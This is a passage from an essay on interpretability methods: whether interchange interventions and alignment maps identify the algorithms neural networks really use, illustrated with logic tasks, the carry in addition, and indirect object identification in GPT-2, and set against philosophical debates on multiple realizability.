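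Sutter and colleagues' results on a logic task are even more telling, because they knew which algorithm each network used. The input has three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" when the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs does too. One algorithm works out whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then checks whether either is true. The other works out whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one outer pair does, then checks whether both are true. The two algorithms always give the same answer. Sutter and colleagues trained one network so that its second layer held the variables of the first algorithm, and another so that it held those of the second. With rotations, the algorithm that each network had learned scored perfectly, while the rival scored about 75% on the first network and about 65% on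 the second. With the powerful maps, the rival did as well as the learned algorithm, or almost as well.

A network can in principle implement two algorithms at once, so a high score for the rival doesn't prove an error. But the powerful maps erased a difference that the researchers had deliberately put there.

One exception was an algorithm that copies the first object and does the rest of the task in one step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every map, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist. A powerful map trained on 1,280,000 interventions got no more than 55% of its training interventions right, but the same kind of map trained on only 1,000 got more than 99% right. That is what one would expect if the map was memorizing cases and didn't have the capacity to memorize all 1,280,000.

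Sutter and colleagues suggest that the network itself makes the job hard. In its third layer, the two closest patterns that agreed on both comparisons were about 0.0003 apart, while the two closest that disagreed were about 0.015 apart, about 45 times as far. For the raw inputs, the ratio was only about two. These distances are between the closest pairs in a sample, so they don't show that the patterns form tight clusters, but they do suggest that training brings some patterns with the same label closer together, which the lookup table never does.

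### Perfect scores from random language models

The researchers then tested Pythia language models with between 31 and 410 million parameters. The task was to complete a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. The algorithm's single variable records the order in which the two names appear. Only the larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learn this task. But a powerful map gave an IIA of 100% for models of every size when their weights were still random.

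A model can fail a task and still score 100% IIA on an algorithm that solves it, because IIA only counts what happens after a swap, and a map can send the swapped pattern to activations that produce the right answer. The fifth assumption, that the network is always correct, matters for runs without interventions.

The model with 410 million parameters began to perform the task at around step 3,000 of training. The largest map, with eight layers, scored close to 100% both before and after that point. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later in training, and a rotation came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. The rotation's score therefore followed the model's ability more closely than the largest map's did. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them toward linear maps such as the rotation, but that they can't turn the intuition into an argument. They also found that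 rotations sometimes score higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may partly learn the task.

The test sentences in these experiments were new, but the names in them could also appear in the training sentences. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a map that worked for the random model. For the trained model, the powerful map still scored 100% and the rotation did reasonably well.

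### Rocks and automata

Philosophers met a similar problem with an early view that a physical system performs a computation if its states can be mapped to those of a computational model so that the transitions correspond. Geiger and colleagues trace the best-known objections to Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992. In outline, a rock passes through a series of states, and so does a running program. If any mapping is allowed, we can pair their first states, their second states, and so on. The rock then counts as running the program, and the claim that a brain runs one becomes trivial.

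David Chalmers answered in the 1990s that the states of a computation have several components, that each component must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and that the causal relations among the parts must match those among the components. A list of the rock's successive states doesn't meet this condition because it doesn't include what would have happened if one part had been different.

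Constructive abstraction is the same kind of requirement, and the theorem shows that it doesn't rule out triviality when the alignment map is unrestricted. In the "and" network, P had its own coordinate, and every swap gave the result that the algorithm predicted. But that coordinate was part of the network only in the sense that our table defined it. So Chalmers's answer seems to need a limit on what counts as a part, and people who study networks disagree about what that limit should be.

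The theorem is narrower than the argument about the rock because it applies only to networks that already give the right answers and are big enough to hold the algorithm. It therefore doesn't imply that a rock can add. But it leaves open which of the algorithms that solve the task a network uses, which is usually what interpretability researchers want to know.

### Should researchers allow only linear maps?

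The most obvious response is to go back to allowing only rotations and other linear maps. One reason is that if a variable is a weighted sum of one layer's numbers, the next layer can read it in one step. The logic task also supports the restriction, since linear maps distinguished the real algorithm from its rival there.

But some real variables are not linear. Geiger and colleagues describe work by Csordás and colleagues (2024), who trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction in activation space and its position in the sequence as a magnitude. Recovering a later symbol requires first removing the symbols stored at larger magnitudes, so the researchers called these representations "onions".

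A version with two symbols shows why linear maps fail here. Suppose the vector for *a* points along the horizontal axis and the vector for *b* along the vertical one. The network adds the vectors for the symbols in a sequence, giving the first length 1 and the second length 0.1.

| Sequence | Activation pattern | Horizontal minus vertical |
|---|---|---|
| aa | (1.1, 0) | 1.1 |
| ab | (1, 0.1) | 0.9 |
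| ba | (0.1, 1) | −0.9 |
| bb | (0, 1.1) | −1.1 |

When decoding a pattern, the larger coordinate gives the first symbol. After 1 is subtracted from that coordinate, whichever coordinate is then larger gives the second symbol. A pattern therefore counts as *aa* when the difference in the last column is above 1, and as *ab* when it is between 0 and 1.

All four patterns lie on one straight line, along which the second symbol runs *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, so no single cut across the line can separate the *a* cases from the *b* cases. Interchange interventions also fail. If the base is *aa* and we swap only the second symbol, the source *ba* should change nothing, because its second symbol is also *a*, while the source *ab* should turn the base into *ab*. But *ba* differs from *aa* by (−1, 1) and *ab* differs from it by (−0.1, 0.1), so a linear swap moves the base in the same direction for both sources,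 and ten times as far for *ba*. If the longer move leaves the difference above 1, so does the shorter one, and the swap from *ab* has no effect.

A network that repeats the sequence correctly must keep track of the second symbol somehow, and the decoding rule is short and works for every sequence. Banning non-linear maps would therefore exclude a variable that should be accepted. It is less clear how much this matters for language models. Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a large pretrained model realizes a causal variable non-linearly. Researchers have found that models arrange the days of the week in a circle, but a circle lies in a plane, and a linear map can pick out the plane as a whole.

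Geiger and colleagues expect that researchers will have to deal with more complicated shapes, and they cite two papers from 2026. Karkada and colleagues connect the geometry of a model's representations with symmetries in the statistics of language, and Wurgaft and colleagues connect it with the geometry of the model's behavior. If this work holds up, researchers may be able to allow a curved map when the model's training explains the curve, rather than allowing every curve or none.

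### A linear map can also invent a variable

The linear restriction can also be too permissive. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues imagine a language model that makes English verbs agree with their subjects in number. They add one unit that holds −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The unit has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect anything.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a gender coordinate g, which is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman", and a coordinate n that controls the verb, which is singular when n is below zero and plural when n is above. Every test sentence has a singular subject, so n is always −1. A linear map can use g as the variable's coordinate and n − g as the other one. For "the man", n − g is 0. If we replace g with +1, the value from "the woman", and hold n − g at 0, then n becomes +1 when we convert back, and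 the model writes "the man are". The subject's gender appears to control the number of the verb, although the model never uses g.

With a rotation, a swap can raise n by at most half the difference in g. Here that would bring n exactly to zero, so the trick narrowly fails. It works if gender separates the patterns more widely. Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can create such "parasite features", but under stricter conditions than general linear maps.

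They then looked for the same effect in a real model, Pythia with about a billion parameters, without adding any units. Rotations had some effect on the verb, but not consistently. A rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates had a strong effect in many layers. When they moved patterns around the plane of those two coordinates, they found that one direction separated masculine from feminine subjects and the perpendicular direction changed the verb. For genuine number agreement, by contrast, the patterns already lay in the region that produced the matching verb, and the two directions were not perpendicular.

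Comparing swapped patterns with natural ones offers a test that IIA alone doesn't. Under the parasitic map, the natural pattern for "the woman" and the swapped pattern for "the man" both count as "feminine", but the first leads to a singular verb and the second to a plural one. The label therefore covers realizers with different effects, as Kim feared "pain" does.

This example is harmless because nobody would believe that a subject's gender makes an English verb plural. The danger lies in variables that researchers have good reason to expect, such as the carry in two-digit addition, another example in the same paper.

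### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues instead accept that an unrestricted map can establish that a network implements an algorithm, but deny that this always explains anything. If implementation means that one can control the system in the way the algorithm describes, the lookup table qualifies, because we can set P to true or false in the "and" network and get the predicted answer every time. They suggest that one might read the proof constructively, as a recipe for gaining this kind of control.

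They also stress that the recipe is hard to follow, and write that Sutter's team couldn't learn the required interventions even with deep reversible networks. That is true of the algorithm that copies the first object, but not in general, since the same kind of map scored 100% on random language models.

In their view, an explanation has to do more than describe one system on a fixed list of inputs, because we usually see a small sample of what a system does and want to know what it will do next. Suppose a child solves the equality puzzle with shapes and smiling or frowning faces. If we explain this by saying that the child compares each pair and then compares the results, we should expect the child to solve a puzzle with arrows too, as long as they can tell up from down. If the child fails the arrow puzzle, the variable we found represents sameness of faces or shapes at best.

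Geiger and colleagues' evidence from language models is a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, which used only linear maps. Huang's team located the variables a model uses for a task, then tried to predict its behavior on unfamiliar versions of the task. One task asks whether a price lies between two others, and an unfamiliar version might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. According to Geiger and colleagues, knowing the variables helped with prediction on versions where other methods could fail. Roughly, a model answered correctly when it had matched the new input to an algorithm it already used.

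This is good evidence that variables found with linear maps can support predictions. It is weaker evidence for the reply's other claim, that gerrymandered variables can't, because the study didn't use unrestricted maps. The experiment with new names comes closer to showing this, since the same kind of powerful map carried over to new names in the trained model but not in the random one.

### Is predictive success the same thing as projectibility?

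Kim asked whether we can predict what the next sample of jade will be like from the samples we have seen. Geiger and colleagues ask almost the same question about a network's variables, so their reply to the theorem is close to Kim's reply to Fodor. Both argue that a label can be perfectly accurate and still not support any predictions.

Sutter and colleagues tested their maps for the equality task on 10,000 new interventions, with new random numbers in every object, and the maps scored over 80% on random networks. A researcher who had seen a long run of successful swaps would have been right to expect the next to succeed, so by Kim's standard the grouping was projectible. But the network did not make this grouping. The map was a reversible neural network, which can learn to compare two lists of numbers, and the random network only had to preserve enough information about its input for the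 map to do so. The researcher would therefore have been predicting the behavior of the map and the network together.

A better test is whether the variable helps predict the network's behavior when nobody intervenes. A researcher who finds "the first pair matches" in a trained equality network can predict its answers from that variable and its counterpart for the second pair. In the random network, the same variable has the same high IIA but doesn't help predict the answers, because the network has not learned the task. Geiger and colleagues express this as a preference for vehicles that are "native to how the system works". In practice, this means checking predictions about unmodified runs as well as swaps, and choosing new inputs that vary in ways the inputs used to fit the map did not.

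Predictions of that sort aren't enough by themselves either. A falling barometer predicts storms, but moving the needle won't prevent one. A network may likewise contain a number that predicts its answers but that no later layer uses. The lookup table has the opposite problem. Changing P changes the answer as the algorithm requires, but the table doesn't give the value of P for an input that isn't already in it. Block suspected that projectible kinds and causally efficacious kinds might not be the same. In neural networks they aren't, so a claim that a network has some variable needs evidence of both projectibility and causal efficacy.

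## Is the carry in addition one kind or several?

Addition is a good test case because the carry is familiar from adding on paper. When the digits in a column sum to 10 or more, we write the last digit of the sum and add 1 to the column on its left. In 47 + 28, the ones digits sum to 15, so we write 5 and carry 1, and the tens digit of the answer is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. This carry depends only on the ones digits, and it raises the total of the tens column by 1 whatever the tens digits are. A state inside a network plays the role of a carry if it does the same job separately from the rest of the sum.

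### Two ways to carry

In the ones column, as in the invented adding network, the 45 digit pairs that sum to 10 or more are the only source of a carry. The tens column can carry in two ways. Its own digits may reach 10, which we can call a direct carry, or they may sum to 9 and receive a 1 from the ones column, which we can call a relayed carry. The 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 divide as follows:

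| Tens digits | Ones digits | Example | Number of pairs | Carry out of the tens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sum to 10 or more | any | 62 + 71 | 4,500 | 1 (direct) |
| sum to 9 | sum to 10 or more | 47 + 58 | 450 | 1 (relayed) |
| sum to 9 | sum to 9 or less | 42 + 53 | 550 | 0 |
| sum to 8 or less | any | 31 + 24 | 4,500 | 0 |

So 4,950 pairs carry out of the tens column. A network that ignored relayed carries would still get the carry right on 9,550 of the 10,000 pairs, or 95.5%. Interchange interventions would give the same misleadingly high figure, since a swap would fail only when the source was one of the 450 relayed pairs.

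A researcher who had tested only direct carries would be like Kim's collector, whose jade was all jadeite. Random sampling helps a little, but only one carrying pair in eleven is relayed, so a random sample of twenty carrying pairs has about a 15% chance of including no relayed ones. The problem is worse with longer numbers, where a carry can pass through several columns that sum to 9. Only about 1% of the carries in long numbers pass through two or more such columns, and about 0.1% pass through three or more.

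### Networks trained only to add

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers, using 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it has to compute whether a column produces a carry before it writes that column's digit.

The layer has three attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one place in the text to another. To compute the thousands digit of the answer, one head adds the two thousands digits and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Another records whether the hundreds digits sum to 10 or more, exactly 9, or less than 9. The third records whether the tens digits sum to 10 or more. That makes 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez think the rest of the layer has memorized the right digit for each, though they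 did not test this.

If they are right, 30 of the 60 entries include a carry into the thousands, 20 of them direct and 10 relayed. This is close to the invented network with groups A and B. The direct and relayed carries come from different heads, but they lead to the same digit because the table contains that digit in both places. Nothing between the heads and the answer needs to represent "carry = 1" as such.

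The table also has no entry for a carry that starts in the ones column. In 445 + 555, the ones digits sum to 10 and both the tens and the hundreds sum to 9, so the thousands digit should be 1. The head that reads the tens digits does not detect a carry, because 4 + 5 is less than 10, and the network gets the answer wrong. Quirke and Barez predicted this failure from their analysis and then confirmed it. With random digits, it would affect the thousands digit in only 0.45% of sums.

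Quirke and Barez's findings about one digit did not extend to all of them. The model computes the middle digits of the answer, twelve of them in 15-digit addition, by one method. It uses a simplified version for the last two digits. For the first two, it uses a different method that takes advantage of extra computation at the equals sign, but Quirke and Barez did not work out the details.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, later trained 46 networks, most with two or three layers, on numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Their early networks also failed when a carry passed through several columns, so they altered 60% of the training examples to make such cases more common. After this change, 29 of the networks made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions. So how often relayed carries appeared in the training data partly determined whether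 they behaved like direct ones.

The method they found gives each column one of three states: 1 if its digits sum to 10 or more, 0 if they sum to 8 or less, and U, for uncertain, if they sum to 9. To combine two adjacent columns, it keeps the left column's state if that is 0 or 1 and takes the right column's state if the left is U. In 555 + 448, the hundreds and tens are both U and the ones are 1. Combining the hundreds with the tens gives U, and combining that with the ones gives 1, so the answer begins with a 1. Quirke and colleagues call this final value the resolved carry.

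The state U explains why a search for a two-valued carry can fail at one stage and succeed at another. In both 47 + 58 and 42 + 53, the tens digits are 4 and 5, but the tens column carries only in the first sum. A head that reads only the tens digits has the same activation pattern for both, so no value map can give the correct carry for both. At this stage the right variable has three values, and "carry = 1" picks out a set of patterns only after the columns have been combined.

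Quirke and colleagues tested the resolved carry by swapping activations in four of the networks. When a swap changed only the carry that decided a digit, only that digit changed. Swaps between problems with the same carry did not change it. When they gradually varied the input to the last step, the digit jumped at a threshold. Carries with different origins therefore have the same effect, and this similarity is in the network and does not depend on the label. This is the best case so far for treating the carry as one kind.

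The evidence for the other accurate networks is weaker because it comes from an automated search that switched parts off one at a time. Even in the four networks, no single part was necessary, because several heads deliver the resolved carry at once. For additions with more digits, Quirke and colleagues could not determine where the carry comes from. So there is good evidence that the resolved carry is one kind in its effect on the answer digit, but weaker evidence that it is one kind in its origin.

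Some networks may not need to store a carry at all. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) studies masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks and needn't work from left to right. It points out that the answer digit in one column and the two digits added there determine the carry into the next column. When the tens digits sum to 9, an answer digit of 0 means the column carried, as in 47 + 58 = 105, and a 9 means it did not, as in 42 + 53 = 95. A model that has already written the tens digit of the answer can therefore recover the carry from the text, however many columns the carry passed through.

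Producing a carry and using one may also be separate processes. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) sorts 5,598 snippets of addition that language models worked out in writing. Snippets that record a new carry, such as "Write down 0, carry over 1", formed a category of 405. The 195 that add in an earlier carry did not fall into a single cluster and had to be identified by their wording. Text is only indirect evidence about activations, but an experiment that finds the carry where a model records it may still miss where the model uses it.

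### Does one column's carry work like another's?

A researcher who has found the carry into one column will want to know whether the carries into other columns work the same way. The design of *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) makes this easy to check. The paper trains small models on two-digit sums and tests them on three-digit sums, with separate test sets for sums with a carry into the hundreds (such as 289 + 173), sums without one (such as 241 + 320), and sums with a carry into a new thousands digit (such as 782 + 289).

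The clearest evidence that columns can differ comes from multiplication, where carries are larger. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer transformers to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. Their best network answered 89% of problems correctly with a space between digits, compared with 1% without spaces. The network predicts each answer digit from the space just before it, and its activations there lie roughly on a ring. In the column they examined most closely, position around the ring corresponds to the incoming carry, which ranges from 0 to 30. Each column has its own ring, so the set of activations that realize a given carry value has a different shape in each column.

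To test whether the network uses these states, Satariyan and colleagues paired problems whose column totals matched but whose incoming carries differed, and copied the activations at one position from one problem to the other. For column 3 (counting from 0 at the right), copying the state at the space before the digit gave the digit implied by the copied carry in 46% of cases after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. For column 4, the same operation had no effect until after the fifth layer, where it worked in only 15% of cases. In the third and fourth layers, the carry for column 4 was at the space for the next column to the left, where copying worked in 36% to 39% of cases.

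The carries in columns 3 and 4 have the same arithmetic role, but they have different shapes and reach the answer by different routes. A researcher who had studied only column 3 would therefore have looked for column 4's carry in the wrong place. Within column 3 the carry behaves like a single variable, since changing it by various amounts shifted the digit by the right amount in 95% to 100% of cases.

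Satariyan and colleagues also note that, because the paired problems in this test had the same column total, the state they copied might have held the total plus the carry, with no separate record of the carry. They suggest repeating the experiment with totals that differ in their last digit.

### Looking for a carry in language models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) take up the same question for general-purpose language models in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. One of its tasks is two-digit addition, and their algorithm for it has a variable for the carry out of the ones column. They looked for this variable in Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters), which got 65% of the sums right, and Llama-3.1 (8 billion), which got 96% right. They scored swaps only on problems the model could already solve.

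Half the swaps use random pairs of problems, and the other half use pairs that differ only in the carry, such as 17 + 75, which has a carry, and 11 + 71, which doesn't. The best method in the best layer reached an IIA of 44% for Gemma-2 and 65% for Llama-3.1. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma-2 results as chance and the Llama-3.1 results as "only faint signs of success".

The baseline for these scores is about 25%, which is what a swap with no effect should score overall. Two random problems have the same carry about half the time, and in those cases the unchanged answer is correct. In the carry-only pairs, the unchanged answer is always wrong.

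A swap that copies the answer's tens digit, along with any hundreds digit, would do much better without involving a carry. It is always right on the carry-only pairs. For example, removing the carry from 17 + 75 should change the answer from 92 to 82, and 11 + 71 is also 82, so copying its 8 gives the correct digit. On random pairs, copying is right only when the tens digits of the two problems have the same sum, about 6.7% of the time, so the average over the two kinds of pair is about 53%. Gemma-2's 44% is well above the floor, but a state that holds the answer's tens digit could explain all of it.

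Mueller and colleagues reach the same diagnosis for Llama-3.1. They think the middle-layer activations that at first seem to represent the carry probably represent the tens digit of the answer, and they report "a total failure" with random pairs. If Llama-3.1 had scored 100% on the carry-only pairs, its 65% average would imply only 30% on the random ones, which is worse than doing nothing. They conclude that these models may have no carry variable, or may represent it non-linearly, like the "onions" in recurrent networks.

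Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, tried again with a new method that needs only the two sums the carry distinguishes, such as 75 and 65 for 47 + 28, rather than a list of correct answers to the swaps. Their best layers reached 46% for Gemma-2 and 64% for Llama-3.1, and a random subspace scored 26%, close to the floor we calculated. In November 2026 the benchmark's public leaderboard still had no entry for arithmetic.

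In one layer of Gemma-2, IIA rose from 46.3% to 71.3% when Muratore and Mathis asked only which of the two sums the model preferred. They take this to mean that the carry does move, but that the model then often writes some third number. The copied tens digit could also produce this result. It would always favor the right sum in the carry-only pairs, and if it left the choice to chance in random pairs, the score would be 75%.

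They also trained a small controller to push Gemma-2 toward either sum on request, without using a second problem. One version succeeded on 75% of new requests, while copying from a real problem succeeded on about 51%, where chance is 50%. This shows that the controller can make the model answer as if the carry had changed. It is weaker evidence that the model has a carry, because they trained the controller to produce exactly that change.

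### Adding without a carry

Llama-3.1 adds two-digit numbers correctly 96% of the time, so if it has no carry, it must add some other way. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin and colleagues, gives the best-known answer, describing arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics". Many individual neurons respond to numbers in a particular range or with a particular pattern, and each makes certain answers more likely. For example, Nikankin's team classifies one neuron in layer 30 as responding to results from 4 to 6 and results that fit the pattern 005, and the answers this neuron promotes most include "5", "005" and "05". According to Satariyan and colleagues, the team found no part of the model that passes carries along.

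Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku points to the same conclusion. Quirke and colleagues report that the model adds by combining lookup tables with an estimate of the answer's size. *Language model mysteries revealed*, a newsletter summary of the research, mentions parallel paths for mental arithmetic.

Such a model doesn't need a carry. Suppose that, for 47 + 28, one path looks up 7 and 8 and finds that the answer ends in 5, while another estimates that the answer is between 71 and 80. Only 75 fits both. The model never works out whether 7 + 8 reaches 10, and any estimate that narrows the answer to ten consecutive numbers would work.

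A helix gives the same result geometrically. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), cited in *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), proposed that language models use trigonometry to add. Suppose, to simplify, that a model places each number on a helix that turns once every ten numbers. The angle gives the last digit and the height gives the size. For 47 and 28, the angles are 252° and 288°, which add up to 540°, or a turn and a half. Half a turn is the angle for 5. The heights add up to 75. The summed angle gives the last digit and the summed height gives the tens, so no carry is needed.

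Does such a model have a carry with many realizers, or no carry? The model has the information needed to deduce the carry. If the total is 75 and the tens digits contribute 60, the ones digits gave 15, so the carry is 1. A trained classifier could therefore read off the carry, and a sufficiently powerful alignment map could probably swap it between problems. But the model's state is the total, which mixes the carry with the tens digits. Copying that state from another problem also copies the other problem's tens digits, so the swap fails on random pairs.

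If the carry in Llama-3.1 has many realizers, swaps should work between problems with different tens digits, as they should for the resolved carry in the small networks. If the model has only a total and nothing that plays the role of a carry, swaps should work when the tens digits match and fail otherwise, which is what Mueller and colleagues found. The evidence favors the second reading, though a non-linear carry would produce the same pattern under linear maps. Both models in the benchmark are small ones from 2024, so the finding may not extend to today's larger models.

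Satariyan and colleagues see no conflict between these results and their own, because large language models learned arithmetic from data that never required systematic carrying, whereas a small network trained on long multiplication had to carry systematically. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask whether the carry is one kind without specifying the network.

### A carry that varies continuously

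Long sums are harder to do by estimating, because an estimate has to be very precise to determine a digit in the middle. Wen and colleagues studied how Qwen3-4B, a language model with 36 layers, adds three ten-digit numbers, where a column can receive a carry of 0, 1 or 2. The model writes one digit at a time and got about 86% of them right.

In the final layer, the activation patterns form ten groups, one for each digit the model is about to write, and each group divides into three according to the incoming carry. The realizers of "carry = 1" therefore lie in ten separate regions. Simple classifiers still identified the carry from these patterns 96.8% of the time, so the regions have something in common.

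Wen and colleagues think the model first estimates a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential, and then rounds it down to get the carry. The potential for a column is the sum of the digits in the column to its right divided by 10, plus the sum of the digits in the next column divided by 100, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits sum to 14 and the ones digits to 11, so the potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1.

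If the estimate is slightly noisy, mistakes should be common when the potential is close to a whole number and rare halfway between. The observed errors followed this pattern, and a curve based on random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 accounted for 80% of their variation. The carry also seems to be less accurate than the column sum. Combining the column sum decoded from the model with the true carry gave 96.0% of digits right, while combining the true column sum with the decoded carry gave only 90.5%.

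They also pushed activations in the direction that leads from a carry of 1 to a carry of 2. Activations close to a boundary switched digits after a small push and those farther away needed a larger one, as the theory predicts. But they did this in the final layer with the column sum held fixed, where raising the carry from 1 to 2 is the same as raising the digit from 4 to 5, so the direction may represent the digit rather than the carry. The benchmark had the same ambiguity. The pattern of errors is better evidence because it shows what the model does without intervention.

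For two numbers below 100, the carry potential at the hundreds column is their sum divided by 100, and the tens column carries when the potential reaches 1. A model that used this potential would handle direct and relayed carries by a single route. Relayed carries would be the cases with a potential between 1.00 and 1.08, close to the boundary, while direct carries range from 1.00 to 1.98. If we assume the same noise as in Qwen3-4B, the model would miss about 32% of relayed carries and under 2% of direct ones.

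The model handles all carries in the same way, but a researcher who saw those error rates might conclude that it uses a separate, less reliable mechanism for relayed carries. The researcher could test this by comparing the model's errors on two sums that both equal 100. In 50 + 50 the tens column carries directly, and in 47 + 53 it relays a carry from the ones. A model that rounds off a noisy total should miss the carry equally often in both, while one that has trouble with relaying should fail only on 47 + 53.

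## Is "which name is the subject" one kind or several?

The sums 50 + 50 and 47 + 53 are useful because two accounts of the carry agree on most sums but disagree on this pair. Researchers have used the same approach to study how a language model tracks who is doing what in a sentence, and found two variables under one label.

Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary". To get this right, a model must register in some way that John is the subject of the second clause, the one who does the giving. Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. (In research on how models recall facts, "subject token" means something else: the last word of an entity's name, such as "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in".)

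Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, does this. They measured its success by the logit difference, which here is Mary's logit minus John's. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next word before turning the scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for "Mary" over "John". The right name outscored the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A third word may still outscore both names, which is probably why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower success rate of 79.7%.

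### The circuit

Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that are mainly responsible for the model's answer, each copying information from the earlier words it attends to. At the second "John", several heads attend to the first "John" or to the word just after it, which adds the information that the name has occurred before. Four heads at the end of the sentence then attend to the second "John" and copy this information. Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads because their output makes three other heads, the name mover heads, attend less to the subject. The name mover heads attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

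The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the subject's name, so that the name movers avoid "John" wherever it occurs, or the subject's position, so that they avoid the second of the two names, whatever it is. Either signal would give the right answer on every ordinary sentence.

### Swapping the order of the names

To separate the two, Wang and colleagues ran the model on one sentence (the base) and replaced the output of the four S-inhibition heads with their output on another (the source). Suppose the base is the sentence above, where John is the subject and his name comes second. The table gives an example of each type of source and the average logit difference after the swap, with positive numbers favoring "Mary".

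| Source sentence | Subject's name | Subject's position | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John …, John gave | John | second | 3.55 |
| When John and Mary …, John gave | John | first | −0.99 |
| When John and Mary …, Mary gave | Mary | second | 1.77 |
| When Mary and John …, Mary gave | Mary | first | −3.16 |

In the second row the subject is still John, but the swap makes the model prefer "John". If the heads passed on only the name, the swap would change nothing. They have passed on the information that the subject came first, and in the base sentence the first name is Mary. In the third row the name changes and the position doesn't, and the model still prefers "Mary", but by about half as much as before.

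Wang and colleagues also used sources with unrelated names, and found that a simple formula fits all the results:

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99n

p is 1 if the position signal matches the base sentence and −1 if it is reversed. n is defined the same way for the name signal, but is 0 for unrelated names. The formula's average error is 7% of the normal logit difference, and it attributes about 70% of the model's preference for "Mary" to the position and the other 30% to the name.

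If a researcher had used only sources like the one in the last row, every swap would have reversed both signals at once. The results would fit the hypothesis that the heads carry one variable, "the subject", with no sign of a second. IIA could also miss the name signal, because it records only which name the model prefers. An algorithm that uses only the position predicts the preferred name correctly in all four rows, at least on average, so it could get a very high score.

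The position and name signals also have different origins. When Wang and colleagues intervened on the earlier heads that detect repetition, changing the position had at least 88% of the effect of changing it in the S-inhibition heads. Changing only the name had less than 8% of that effect, so the name must reach the S-inhibition heads mostly by some other route.

"Position" may be a rough label. Adding words at the start of the sentence made almost no difference (3.56 before and 3.57 after), so the signal doesn't seem to record where in the text the first "John" is. Wang and colleagues suspect it mostly records the distance between the two Johns. In that case "second" covers several distances, since a longer middle clause puts more words between them.

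### Heads that take over

When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads, which normally contribute little, had taken over. Of eight such "backup name movers" that they selected, four behave much like the originals, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two follow neither pattern. They guess that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

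This is close to Kim's engineer, who gives a system alternative mechanisms for the same state. It also shows why removing a part is a poor test of what the part does, because a researcher who removed the name movers and still saw the right answer might conclude that they had no role. The backups are also hard to classify as realizers. When the network runs normally, the original name movers mostly realize the state "a head is copying Mary to the output". If we also count damaged networks, the realizers include heads that work in several other ways.

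The list of 26 heads is not complete either. With everything else disabled, these heads reproduce 87% of the normal logit difference. But Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and in the worst case they found a gap of 3.09 between the two, almost as large as the normal logit difference.

### Finding the signals separately

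Wang and colleagues showed that the four S-inhibition heads together carry two signals, but they did not work out which head carries which. Mueller and colleagues took up this question in their benchmark. They refitted the formula on their own sentences and got similar weights, 2.005 for position and 0.768 for name. They then treated position and name as separate variables, tested each against every subset of the four heads, and measured how far the logit difference after a swap was from the formula's prediction.

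Mueller and colleagues found that position fitted best with three of the heads together (heads 3 and 9 in layer 7 and head 6 in layer 8), for a mean squared error of 2.45. For the name, they chose the remaining head, head 10 in layer 8, with an error of 2.82. Larger sets that suited position were bad for the name. For example, one set of three heads had an error of 2.90 for position and 10.20 for the name. The two variables aren't completely separate, because head 9 in layer 7 belongs to the best set for position but, on its own, did as well for the name (2.80) as the head they chose. When they learned a linear subspace for each variable instead of using whole heads, the errors fell to 2.20 for position and 2.08 for the name.

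These errors are still large. A mean squared error of 2.08 means the prediction is typically off by about 1.4, while reversing the name signal should change the logit difference by only 1.5. Some of this error is unavoidable, since the formula gives the same prediction for every sentence and the model's confidence varies. There is therefore good evidence that the two variables can be told apart, but weaker evidence about exactly where the name is stored. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods improved substantially on the benchmark's search for variables. This result calls for some caution, because a flexible enough map can score 100% even on a random language model.

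### A swap that works by an unused route

Linear methods can go wrong as well. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a swap can change a model's answer in just the right way by using a part of the network that normally plays no role. They illustrate this with a network of three units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0·h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃

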